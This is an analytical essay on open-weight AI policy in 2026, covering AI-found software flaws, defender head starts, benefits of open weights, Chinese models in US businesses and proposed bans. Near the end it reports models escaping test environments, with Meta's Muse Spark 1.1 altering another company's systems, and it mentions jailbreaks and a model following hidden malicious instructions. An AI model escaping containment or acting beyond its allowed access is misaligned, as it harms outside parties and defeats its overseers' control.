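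VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is more convincing. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed only six, all of low severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine. Each report takes time to check, even when it turns out to be wrong.

VulnCheck also found that the number of duplicates in the ledger, meaning flaws that someone else had already reported, rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. If honest researchers keep finding the same flaws independently, attackers with similar tools can probably find them too. That weakens the case for keeping the tools secret, but it also makes patching every flaw more urgent.

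So far, attackers have exploited only a small share of the flaws. According to VulnCheck, that share has held steady at about 1.4% for all CVEs, and attackers have exploited two of the 442 CVEs it credits Anthropic with finding. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

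Even if attackers exploit the same share of flaws, twice as many flaws means twice as many under attack. Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. They had counted 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google and VulnCheck count differently, and both can miss attacks that nobody notices. Neither count measures how many computers were hit, and a single flaw can expose thousands.

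The Google researchers also found that the increase came mainly from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public. A patch shows where the flaw was, so an attacker can ask a model to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out how to break into the old one. In February, for example, BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw in its software that an AI agent had discovered. One group of attackers was using it within four days, and five more groups were using it within a week.

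Defenders are much slower than that. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as cited in ThreatCluster's security news summary *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation*. Only 26% fixed all of them, down from 38%. Publishing a patch makes everyone who installs it promptly safer, but it can temporarily leave an organisation that takes six weeks to install it worse off.

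### Who benefits from better hacking tools

AI can help defenders. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. But the model was closed, and Mozilla has staff who can check reports and can deliver fixes through automatic updates. The result is therefore good evidence for giving defenders strong models, but weaker evidence for publishing the weights.

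Finding flaws is no longer the slowest step in defence. Another thousand people with a flaw-finding model would help only if they also checked the results, wrote patches and got users to install them. Cornelißen's small project checked and reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, and by its own account maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The project is promoting its own service, but maintainers plausibly fixed so many because they could trust the reports.

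Attackers can use unreliable AI tools more readily than defenders because they can try again when an attempt fails. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers can tolerate repeated failure when each attempt is cheap, and that AI makes it worthwhile to attack obscure or custom-built systems that used to take too much work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that defenders in critical sectors are slow to adopt AI tools because there is no standard method for checking that the tools are reliable.

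Wide access therefore probably helps organisations that patch quickly, such as browser makers and large cloud companies, and harms those that patch slowly, such as many hospitals and local governments. Early polling of experts suggests that the balance may favour attackers in the short term, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Defenders could fare better in the longer term if maintainers fix flaws faster than programmers add them, since attackers would then have fewer to find.

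### Biology and the July 2026 dispute

The July letter's signatories argued that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities". They added that open models let many teams find and fix flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Dario Amodei replied on behalf of Anthropic that wide access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and that the opposite seemed at least as likely. His main example was biology, where he worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

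The example is strong because designing those vaccines took far less time than testing, making and distributing them, and a better model speeds up design much more than manufacturing or clinical trials. A virus also spreads without further effort from the attacker, whereas someone exploiting a software flaw loses access to each computer as its owner installs the patch and removes the intruder. Some defences, such as masks and cleaner indoor air, work against many viruses, but people do not need a frontier model to use them.

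Biology also has fewer defenders than software. Millions of organisations have to protect their own computers, but far fewer laboratories and companies design vaccines and treatments. A developer could give them a powerful biology model without publishing the weights, though it might well overlook some good laboratories in poorer countries. The argument that defenders need open weights is therefore much weaker for biology than for software.

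However, Amodei overstated the letter's claim. The letter says that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have and that openness "may be" among the most important paths to safety, not that defenders always gain more than attackers. But the signatories do not compare how much each side gains, so they cannot show that release makes people safer. A defender can also rent a closed model, which will usually be better at hacking than the open-weight models available to criminals. The letter's case is strongest for defenders who cannot afford a closed model, cannot send it their data, or find that its safeguards block legitimate security work.

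Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while the signatories include chip makers and hosting companies that earn more when people run open ones. Amodei wants rigorous tests before release to settle whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly hospitals install patches or how soon a factory can produce a vaccine, which also affect the answer.

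### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give a model to defenders first and to everyone else later, or keep it permanently for people it has vetted. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organisations access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, a model especially good at finding flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Partners often fix flaws in their own products without announcing it, so the public figures understate the benefit. In October Anthropic merged the project with another vetting programme into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

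Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to work out when a head start is useful. The selected defenders must have their protection in place before attackers obtain a similar model elsewhere, and before the developer publishes the weights. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of *d* per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of *a* per year, and the developer publishes after *w* years. If both waiting times are random, with a constant chance of ending at any moment, the probability that defenders finish in time is:

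probability = *d* ÷ (*d* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *a*) × *w*))

Commey's baseline for *a* is 0.95, which means attackers need a little over a year on average. If defenders need six months on average (*d* = 2) and the developer waits six months before publishing (*w* = 0.5), defenders finish in time in 52% of cases. If the developer never publishes, that share rises only to 68%, because attackers may still find a substitute. If defenders instead cut their average time to two months (*d* = 6) and the developer publishes after six, the share rises from 52% to 84%. With these numbers, faster patching helps defenders more than a longer delay.

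Real delays may be shorter than that baseline. UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking would give defenders only four to seven months before a rival's open release ended their head start. Kimi K3's eleven days of hosted access were far fewer than the 43 days organisations typically take to fix a flaw under attack, and that access was open to paying customers in general, not just defenders.

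Commey also warns that withholding a model can delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers. A foreign intelligence agency may steal the weights or copy the model's abilities, while a volunteer who maintains a small program has to wait for a public release. With Commey's illustrative rates, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of ordinary defenders would have a substitute after a year without a release. Publishing at the start would therefore raise access by 39 percentage points for these attackers and 50 points for the defenders. But criminals with no other way to get such a model would go from almost no access to full access, so the net effect of publishing depends on how much harm they would do.

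Commey does not claim to have measured these rates. Controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards and open weights with few restrictions each come out best under some assumptions. A developer considering a head start would need to know how fast its chosen defenders can act and how many of the exposed systems they cover. In Glasswing's first months, the organisations with early access were mostly large enough to protect their own systems, while the maintainers who received the reports were often short of time. Paying people to check reports and write patches might help those maintainers as much as access to the model would.

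## What open weights give, and to whom

Security teams are not the only users of open-weight models. In a May 2026 survey by the research firm SlashData and Mozilla, 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Some developers choose open models to lower their bills, and others to keep their data in-house. The evidence is much stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

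### Research on how models work

A researcher who has the weights can record the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the text it returns. Asking the model to explain its answer is a poor substitute for examining those numbers. Siegel (2026), in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, calls such an explanation "a plausible story assembled after the fact".

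A downloaded model also stays the same. The developer of a hosted model can change or withdraw it, so a scientist who repeats an experiment a year later may get a different result without knowing why. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) rejects most of the claims people make for open-source AI, but still lists stable experiments, reproducible results and the study of models' inner workings among its benefits. Much of what outsiders know about safeguards comes from this kind of work. TamperBench, for example, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, which would hardly have been possible without the weights.

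Weights do not show how a model came to be the way it is. Siegel argues that the training code and data matter most for understanding a model, and that without them people get "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain". Also, the models that worry safety researchers most are usually the newest closed ones, and findings from older open-weight models may not apply to them. A closed developer could give outside researchers deeper access, but it would then decide who gets to study its product.

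### Prices and the freedom to switch

When several companies can host the same model, none of them can charge much more than the others. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, reported in September 2026 that the best open-weight model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index of ability, at 30% of the price. It scored three points below the leading closed model, at 60% of the price.

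By Mozilla's figures, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months. Open models don't explain all of the drop, because chips and training methods also improved.

DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August 2026, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in an open model's list price. Customers who objected were free to take the same weights to another host, whereas customers of a closed model would have to change models, rewrite their instructions and test everything again.

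However, competition among hosts does not always bring prices down. Most of the companies offering Kimi K3 on its first day charged Moonshot's price, perhaps because the licence requires large hosts to negotiate terms with Moonshot. Some of the low prices may also be temporary. The chairmen behind the House Homeland Security Committee report of November 2026 wrote that the leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and receiving support from state funds and subsidised computing.

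A company that runs a model itself saves money only if it uses the model a lot. Renting an eight-chip server that can run Kimi K3, at an assumed $5 per chip per hour, would cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, the same money would buy about 23 billion tokens, or 64 million a day. Below that level, hosted access is cheaper. The threshold could be lower, because hosts also charge for input tokens, or higher, because the company must also pay someone to maintain the server.

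That work seems to be a serious obstacle. SlashData found a 12-point gap between open and closed models in reaching production, nearly all of it in larger organisations. At small businesses, 53% of developers using open models had them in production, compared with 54% for closed models, but at large enterprises the rates were 57% and 73%. Large enterprises have more money for servers, so if cost were the main problem, they should have done better with open models than they did.

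### Keeping data on one's own machines

Customers of a closed model have to trust any promise the developer makes not to read or keep their data. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls such promises "parchment guarantees". If a customer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the data never reaches the developer.

Hospitals are an obvious beneficiary of open weights, because they could get help with diagnosis without sending patients' records to an outside company. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, cites a study of complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital in which Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 suggested possible diagnoses about as well as leading closed models.

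Running a model locally also avoids the delay of sending data to a distant server and back. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search and rescue drone, for which a delay of a few tens of milliseconds can be too long and a lost connection is worse. Only small models fit on a drone, so this doesn't help someone who needs a large model such as Kimi K3.

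A company that rents its open-weight model from a host must still trust someone else with its data. Analysts at theCUBE Research give open weights 8 out of 10 for control over operations, but they warn that an organisation without the staff to run a model will hand the job to a managed service and lose some of that control. Closed developers also tend to include, as standard, security audits, compliance with health-privacy rules and a promise not to keep data, which Mozilla counts among their advantages. A small clinic may well be safer with that package than with a server nobody there knows how to maintain.

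### Local languages and poorer countries

Companies have little reason to build a good model for a language with few paying customers, but open weights let other people build one. Mozilla gives the example of a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that has been building speech models for te reo Māori. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model fits on the handset. But the Māori broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that made them, so local control sometimes depends on keeping part of a system closed.

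By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, 140,000 of Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's models, according to AI Frontiers. These counts show how much people experiment, but not how many of the versions anyone uses. They can include versions made to remove the safeguards.

Government projects are better evidence that people rely on open weights for serious work. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that disclosed their method, 17 started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and four did both, so more than half depend on weights somebody else published.

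Lessig had such countries in mind when he conceded that open-source projects are the only way AI will reach the developing world. But running a model with free weights still takes chips and electricity, and many African projects run on American clouds with the help of American grants. In Mozilla's survey, 28% of developers in South Asia complained of high computing costs, almost the same share as in North America. None of the survey's eight regions is in Africa, where the problem may well be worse.

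### Protection against being cut off

A government can quickly end foreign customers' access to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had lifted the controls by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). A foreign company with downloaded weights could have kept working throughout.

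Saif Khan, a speaker on a panel at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected the episode to push much of the world towards Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". He also observed that many more people were now calling for AI sovereignty, meaning national control over AI systems (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

Continuity is probably the most certain benefit of open weights, because anyone who has the file can keep using the model. But this covers only the version they have downloaded. A ministry that needs a competitive model will also want the next version, and for that it still needs the developer.

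### Whether publication spreads power

If only a few companies offer capable models, they can set prices for everyone else, decide what the models will and will not do, and lobby for rules that keep competitors out. AI Frontiers calls this "digital feudalism", in which workers and public agencies have to "rent their digital plows". Siegel compares it to a few companies buying every library and choosing which books people may read.

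The market is already concentrated. Three providers account for about 88% of American companies' production use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models. The figure excludes models that companies run on their own servers.

Atkinson denies that open-source AI breaks up such oligopolies and argues that it can reinforce existing power. Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that most capable open-weight models come from large companies such as Alibaba, Google and Amazon, or from well-funded start-ups. Nobel and colleagues also point out that technology giants can use openness to entrench themselves. A giant that gives away a model may deprive smaller rivals of the income they would need to train their own.

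Revenue figures suggest that publishing model weights spreads the use of AI more than the ability to build it. Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report* puts open models' share of global AI revenue at 4%, although most developers use them. Users benefit by keeping the money they would have paid, but the makers of open models have much less than their closed rivals to spend on the next generation.

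When anyone can host a model, its developer cannot deny it to a particular customer or raise the price for everybody. Open weights therefore weaken the developer's control over existing models, but whoever can afford to train future models still controls those. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* makes the related argument that computing power becomes the deciding factor between countries as American and Chinese models approach parity.

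### American companies and Chinese models

Because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, a company that adopts one to escape dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic may become dependent on China. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that uncritical adoption would replace one dependency with another.

The Republican chairmen of two US House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, investigated this for seven months and published their report on 20 November 2026. They found that Chinese models made up 41% of the previous year's downloads on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison they used, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo, which came out eleven days after the report, has narrowed that gap.

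The chairmen studied three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details:

- Airbnb runs altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
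- Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its own flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base.

Moolenaar and Garbarino compare this to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models will be harder to remove, because people can alter and rename them and build them into other products.

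Their evidence supports the worry about hidden origins better than the worry about dependence. DoorDash said it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer. The spending threshold for DoorDash's 25 families guarantees a total of only $125,000, a small sum for a company of that size. Cursor's customers, by contrast, could not have weighed the risks of a Chinese model they did not know they were using. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help customers identify such models.

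The committees accepted that hosting the models in the United States greatly reduces the chance that users' data goes directly to China. But it does not change what the models write, and the chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models produced less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company could test for this only if it knew what to look for.

The chairmen also admit that American developers have not offered businesses the same mix of price, performance and flexibility. They acknowledge in a letter sent during the investigation that companies may choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Their twelve recommendations include an American initiative to build open-weight models, alongside proposals to keep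 Chinese models out of federal contract work (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

### What free weights help to sell

Sharma (2026) thinks in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Washington has drawn the wrong lesson from Huawei. China's power came from being the supplier that customers had to go back to. American officials feared spying, but there is no publicly confirmed case of a Huawei backdoor used for state espionage. With AI, Sharma argues, China gives the weights away and earns money and influence from the products and services used with them, such as chips, cloud services and training.

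Ethiopia's telephone network is one of Sharma's examples. In 2006 ZTE offered $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build it and, unlike Western lenders, did not demand economic reforms. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had lost so much bargaining power that it eventually split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some.

Sharma sees the same pattern beginning in AI. Alibaba gives away Qwen to draw customers to its cloud business, and Moonshot's revenue from hosted access has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. In 2025 Malaysia announced what it called sovereign AI, a system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips. It withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, which also suggests that it had limited control over its own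 policy.

Some Chinese sources describe the strategy in similar terms. The House chairmen quote researchers at a state academy who wrote about combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing also supports open weights as a hedge against American restrictions on computing exports.

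The argument about the next release is persuasive, but the argument about the surrounding products is still largely a forecast. Eight Chinese chip makers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on the day it came out, yet moving a Chinese model to American chips takes only days. Airbnb uses Alibaba's weights without using its cloud, and Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately combine American and Chinese bases. Sharma acknowledges that the dependence is shallow today and suggests watching whether altered models, tools and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese models faster than users can move. American companies also use free models to sell other things, but Sharma argues that in China the proceeds support a national strategy, with state-backed chips and data centres.

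### Whether developers will keep publishing

No developer is obliged to publish its next model. Siegel argues that openness a company can withdraw whenever it likes is only a favour, and that users cannot safely build on it. By August 2025, American companies had begun to hold back their best models. AI Frontiers noted that month that OpenAI had released gpt-oss two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. Meta had delayed its largest open model and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold future ones.

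China may also restrict the release of open weights. In July 2026 its commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly including a ban on publication, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In October, Beijing proposed export controls. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri treats the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, had already written that the most powerful Chinese models were unlikely to remain free to download.

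Others are less sure. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that President Xi called for both openness and control in the same speech, and argues that the government has not decided how to balance them. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the October draft as showing that Beijing could cut off the supply, not that it has decided to. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after the draft came out. Amazon's release of Ergo shows that some American companies are also moving towards open weights.

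If publication stopped, existing files would keep working but fall behind. Mozilla reports that on Epoch AI's index, open models trail closed ones by an average of eight points, or about four months, which implies closed models gain roughly two points a month. At that rate, someone left with today's open models would be about 32 points behind after a year. That gap would matter little for sorting customer complaints but a lot for a security team facing attackers with newer models.

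### Who profits from each position

Most of the organisations arguing about open weights earn money from either open or proprietary release. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* distinguishes a small number of laboratories, for which the model is the product, from everyone else, for whom it is a cost or a building block. Foundation Capital is an investment firm, so it has interests here too.

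| Group | Main source of income | Effect of open weights on that income |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developers, such as Anthropic | Access to their models | Free rivals push prices down |
| Chip sellers, such as Nvidia | Processors | More organisations need their own machines |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Rented servers | They can sell models they did not pay to train |
| Open-weight developers, such as Moonshot and Alibaba | Hosted access or cloud services | Free users may become paying customers |
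| Businesses such as Airbnb and DoorDash | Other products | Their costs fall and they can change supplier |

Nvidia organised much of its industry behind the July letter in favour of open weights. Sharma calls Nvidia the closest thing the United States has to a competitor to China's offer to poorer countries, since it makes deals for national AI systems that other American companies will not make. But a government that uses such a deal to avoid relying on either OpenAI or Alibaba becomes dependent on Nvidia, because it has to return there for its next chips.

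Some companies have interests on both sides. OpenAI, which signed the letter a few days after the others, sells closed models and publishes smaller open ones. Microsoft, another signatory, sells access to closed models through its cloud and can also host open ones there.

Anthropic would gain if American businesses stopped using cheap Chinese models, but its published position does not rest on that interest. Anthropic writes that its concern about authoritarian governments using AI for military power or repression applies whether or not the models are open-weight, and whether or not American businesses use them. It suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. Restricting what American companies download would bring Anthropic customers but would do nothing about such a model.

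## Whether banning open models would prevent harm

A ban on open models could restrict which models American companies may download, stop developers from publishing weights, or stop websites from hosting them. These measures would apply to different groups, so an argument against one may not work against another.

### Four kinds of ban

| A ban on | Who has to obey it | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
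| Publishing weights | Developers in the country that passes the law | Publication by developers elsewhere |
| Hosting weights | Download sites, and companies that run the models for customers | Copies that people already have |
| Business use | Companies in that country | Use by individuals, foreigners and criminals |
| Models from named countries | Anyone there who would import, host or use them | Equally capable models from anywhere else |

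Lessig's position is closest to a ban on publishing models above some level of capability. His argument doesn't depend on where a model comes from or whether a business uses it.

In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that would have banned the import of all AI models from China, including open ones, and the export of models to China, according to Just Security, a website about national security law. The House chairmen's more recent proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work is a small ban on business use.

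### The dispute of July 2026

The Trump administration had considered acting against Chinese AI companies before Kimi K3 appeared. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding these firms to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

On 20 July, four days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the government could impose sanctions if foreign developers were stealing from American companies through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. By 24 July the White House was defending open-weight models in general while accusing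 Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

The industry letter came out the same day. Its signatories conceded that modified versions of published weights are hard to trace or reverse, but they opposed a ban. They also defended distillation as a common technique and asked for narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Willison (2026) reported 235 signatories on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*.

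OpenAI signed, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI said it wanted openness within a national framework but did not explain how that would work.

Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He instead asked for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

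Two days later, in the Techdirt post *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Amodei of opposing a ban while trying to outlaw whatever makes open models good. Masnick argued that tests would catch a dangerous ability however a model had acquired it, so a crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety and would only block cheaper competitors. He also feared that compulsory tests would become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies could afford.

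Safety tests would do little about Amodei's main worry, that an authoritarian government will build and use a powerful model itself. A crackdown on distillation would help Anthropic commercially, as Masnick says, but it might also delay the next capable open-weight model. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress it explains. People Masnick consulted doubted that Moonshot could have distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been public only briefly and was offline for part of that time.

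Amodei's plan would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. This exemption partly answers Masnick's worry about the cost of tests, but it would not help a small company that builds a very capable model.

The administration did not ban open models that summer. Its voluntary testing framework explicitly says it should not be read as restricting them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). On 15 October, Zhou wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. But the matter was still open, and six days later Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) carried an objection from China's commerce ministry.

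### Copies that already exist

In 2024 The Economist published Lessig's essay and one by two entrepreneurs headlined "Keep the code behind AI open". The essays conflict less than they seem to, because Lessig would share the code too and wants to restrict only the weights, but a thread on a programmers' forum, *Open- or Closed-source for AI?*, lists the two headlines as opposing sides. In 2026 other writers made the more practical objection that a ban would fail even if the danger were real.

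Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, argues that people around the world copy weights within minutes of publication. He says an American ban would therefore stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights. MacCarthy (2026) quotes Peng but disagrees with him in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

Peng is right about models that are already public. No law, including any of the four bans, can recall Kimi K3. A ban on hosting could make new downloads harder, but anyone determined to get the file has been able to since July. A ban on publishing could prevent the release of a successor, before any public copies exist, if the developer has to obey it.

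Existing copies also become less dangerous over time in some fields. A model that was good at breaking into networks in 2026 will be less useful to criminals once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. In biology, the danger may last much longer, since the human body's vulnerabilities are harder to fix than those in software.

### Foreign developers

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, and Kevin Xu, who writes about technology, opposed a ban a month before Kimi K3 appeared. They argued that American limits on open models would discourage competition and research at home and push the rest of the world to adopt China's models (Lambert and Xu, 2026, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*). They wrote mostly about a ban's drawbacks and less about whether it would prevent harm, but they accepted that open models approaching frontier capabilities are worth monitoring for security.

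The export controls of June 2026 offer some evidence for their view, though the models involved were closed. The controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic turned Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They stayed off for 18 days, which helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*.

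Lawfare reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the American order and advertised it as a model anyone could use across borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The order did not cause either release, since training a large model takes more than a day, but it gave Z.ai a good selling point. The timing also shows how soon customers who lose one model can find another.

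The effect of a ban on publishing open models depends heavily on the nationality of the leading developer. In Raschka's December comparison, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A US ban on publication by American developers would have left the gap at 93 days, because criminals would have lost Ergo but kept Kimi. A Chinese ban alone could have widened it to as much as 177 days.

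An American ban on publishing model weights would therefore have done almost nothing to keep the strongest open-weight abilities from criminals in 2026. It would also have removed the main alternative to Chinese models for businesses that worry about relying on China.

That could change if China adopts the limits it has been considering. Foreign developers will keep publishing models only while their governments let them, and most of the strongest of those models come from China.

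MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on a few narrow dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. He would also require any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules. Amodei likewise thinks tests would have to be global to work, and that China may agree to some because it has its own reasons to fear a biological attack.

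Threatening to cut off access to the American market puts less pressure on developers of open-weight models than on makers of most other products. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models without having paid the developers, so the developers would lose little money if the two companies stopped. The threat would matter more to Moonshot, which earns money from hosted access, or to Alibaba, which wants customers for its cloud.

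### Who obeys the rule

Amodei objects to a ban on business use because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". If Airbnb had to stop using Qwen to summarise support calls, a criminal gang with a copy of the model could still use it. The same objection applies to a ban on models from named countries, because criminals would ignore that too and could switch to an American open-weight model if it were just as good.

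The objection that criminals would ignore the law fails against a ban on publishing weights, because the developer is the one who has to obey it. Criminals cannot download weights that nobody has published. They would have to steal the weights, train a similar model or get round the safeguards of a closed one, all of which are harder than downloading a file.

A ban on business use could still protect companies from faults such as the DeepSeek model's tendency to follow hidden malicious instructions. But the same reasoning would justify banning an American model with the same fault. A rule based on tests for such faults would protect companies better than one based on the developer's nationality.

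Bans on business use and on Chinese models would also do a lot of harm to start-ups and researchers. An industry coalition quoted by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, called denying American start-ups access to models available abroad "a tax on intelligence", since foreign competitors could still use all of them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

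### Misuse of closed models

Opponents of a ban often point out that closed models are not safe either. Siegel wrote in Fortune that "they leak, they get jailbroken". A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's safeguards. The signatories of the NVIDIA letter add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

MacCarthy gives a good example, although he favours stricter rules. In a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because an outside testing company set up the test wrongly, and the model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after it started selling access to the model. Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, but did not break into anyone else's site.

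This argument applies equally to all four bans. It means that each can achieve less, but not that any would achieve nothing. A ban would prevent no harm if criminals could do everything with a jailbroken closed model that they can do with an open-weight one, but it could prevent most of the harm if they can do only a fifth as much before the developer closes their accounts.

MacCarthy instead uses the accidents to argue against exempting Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta planned in August to publish, from the tests its closed predecessor needed. That seems right, because a model that can break out of a test can do so whether or not its weights are public.

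### Use that moves out of sight

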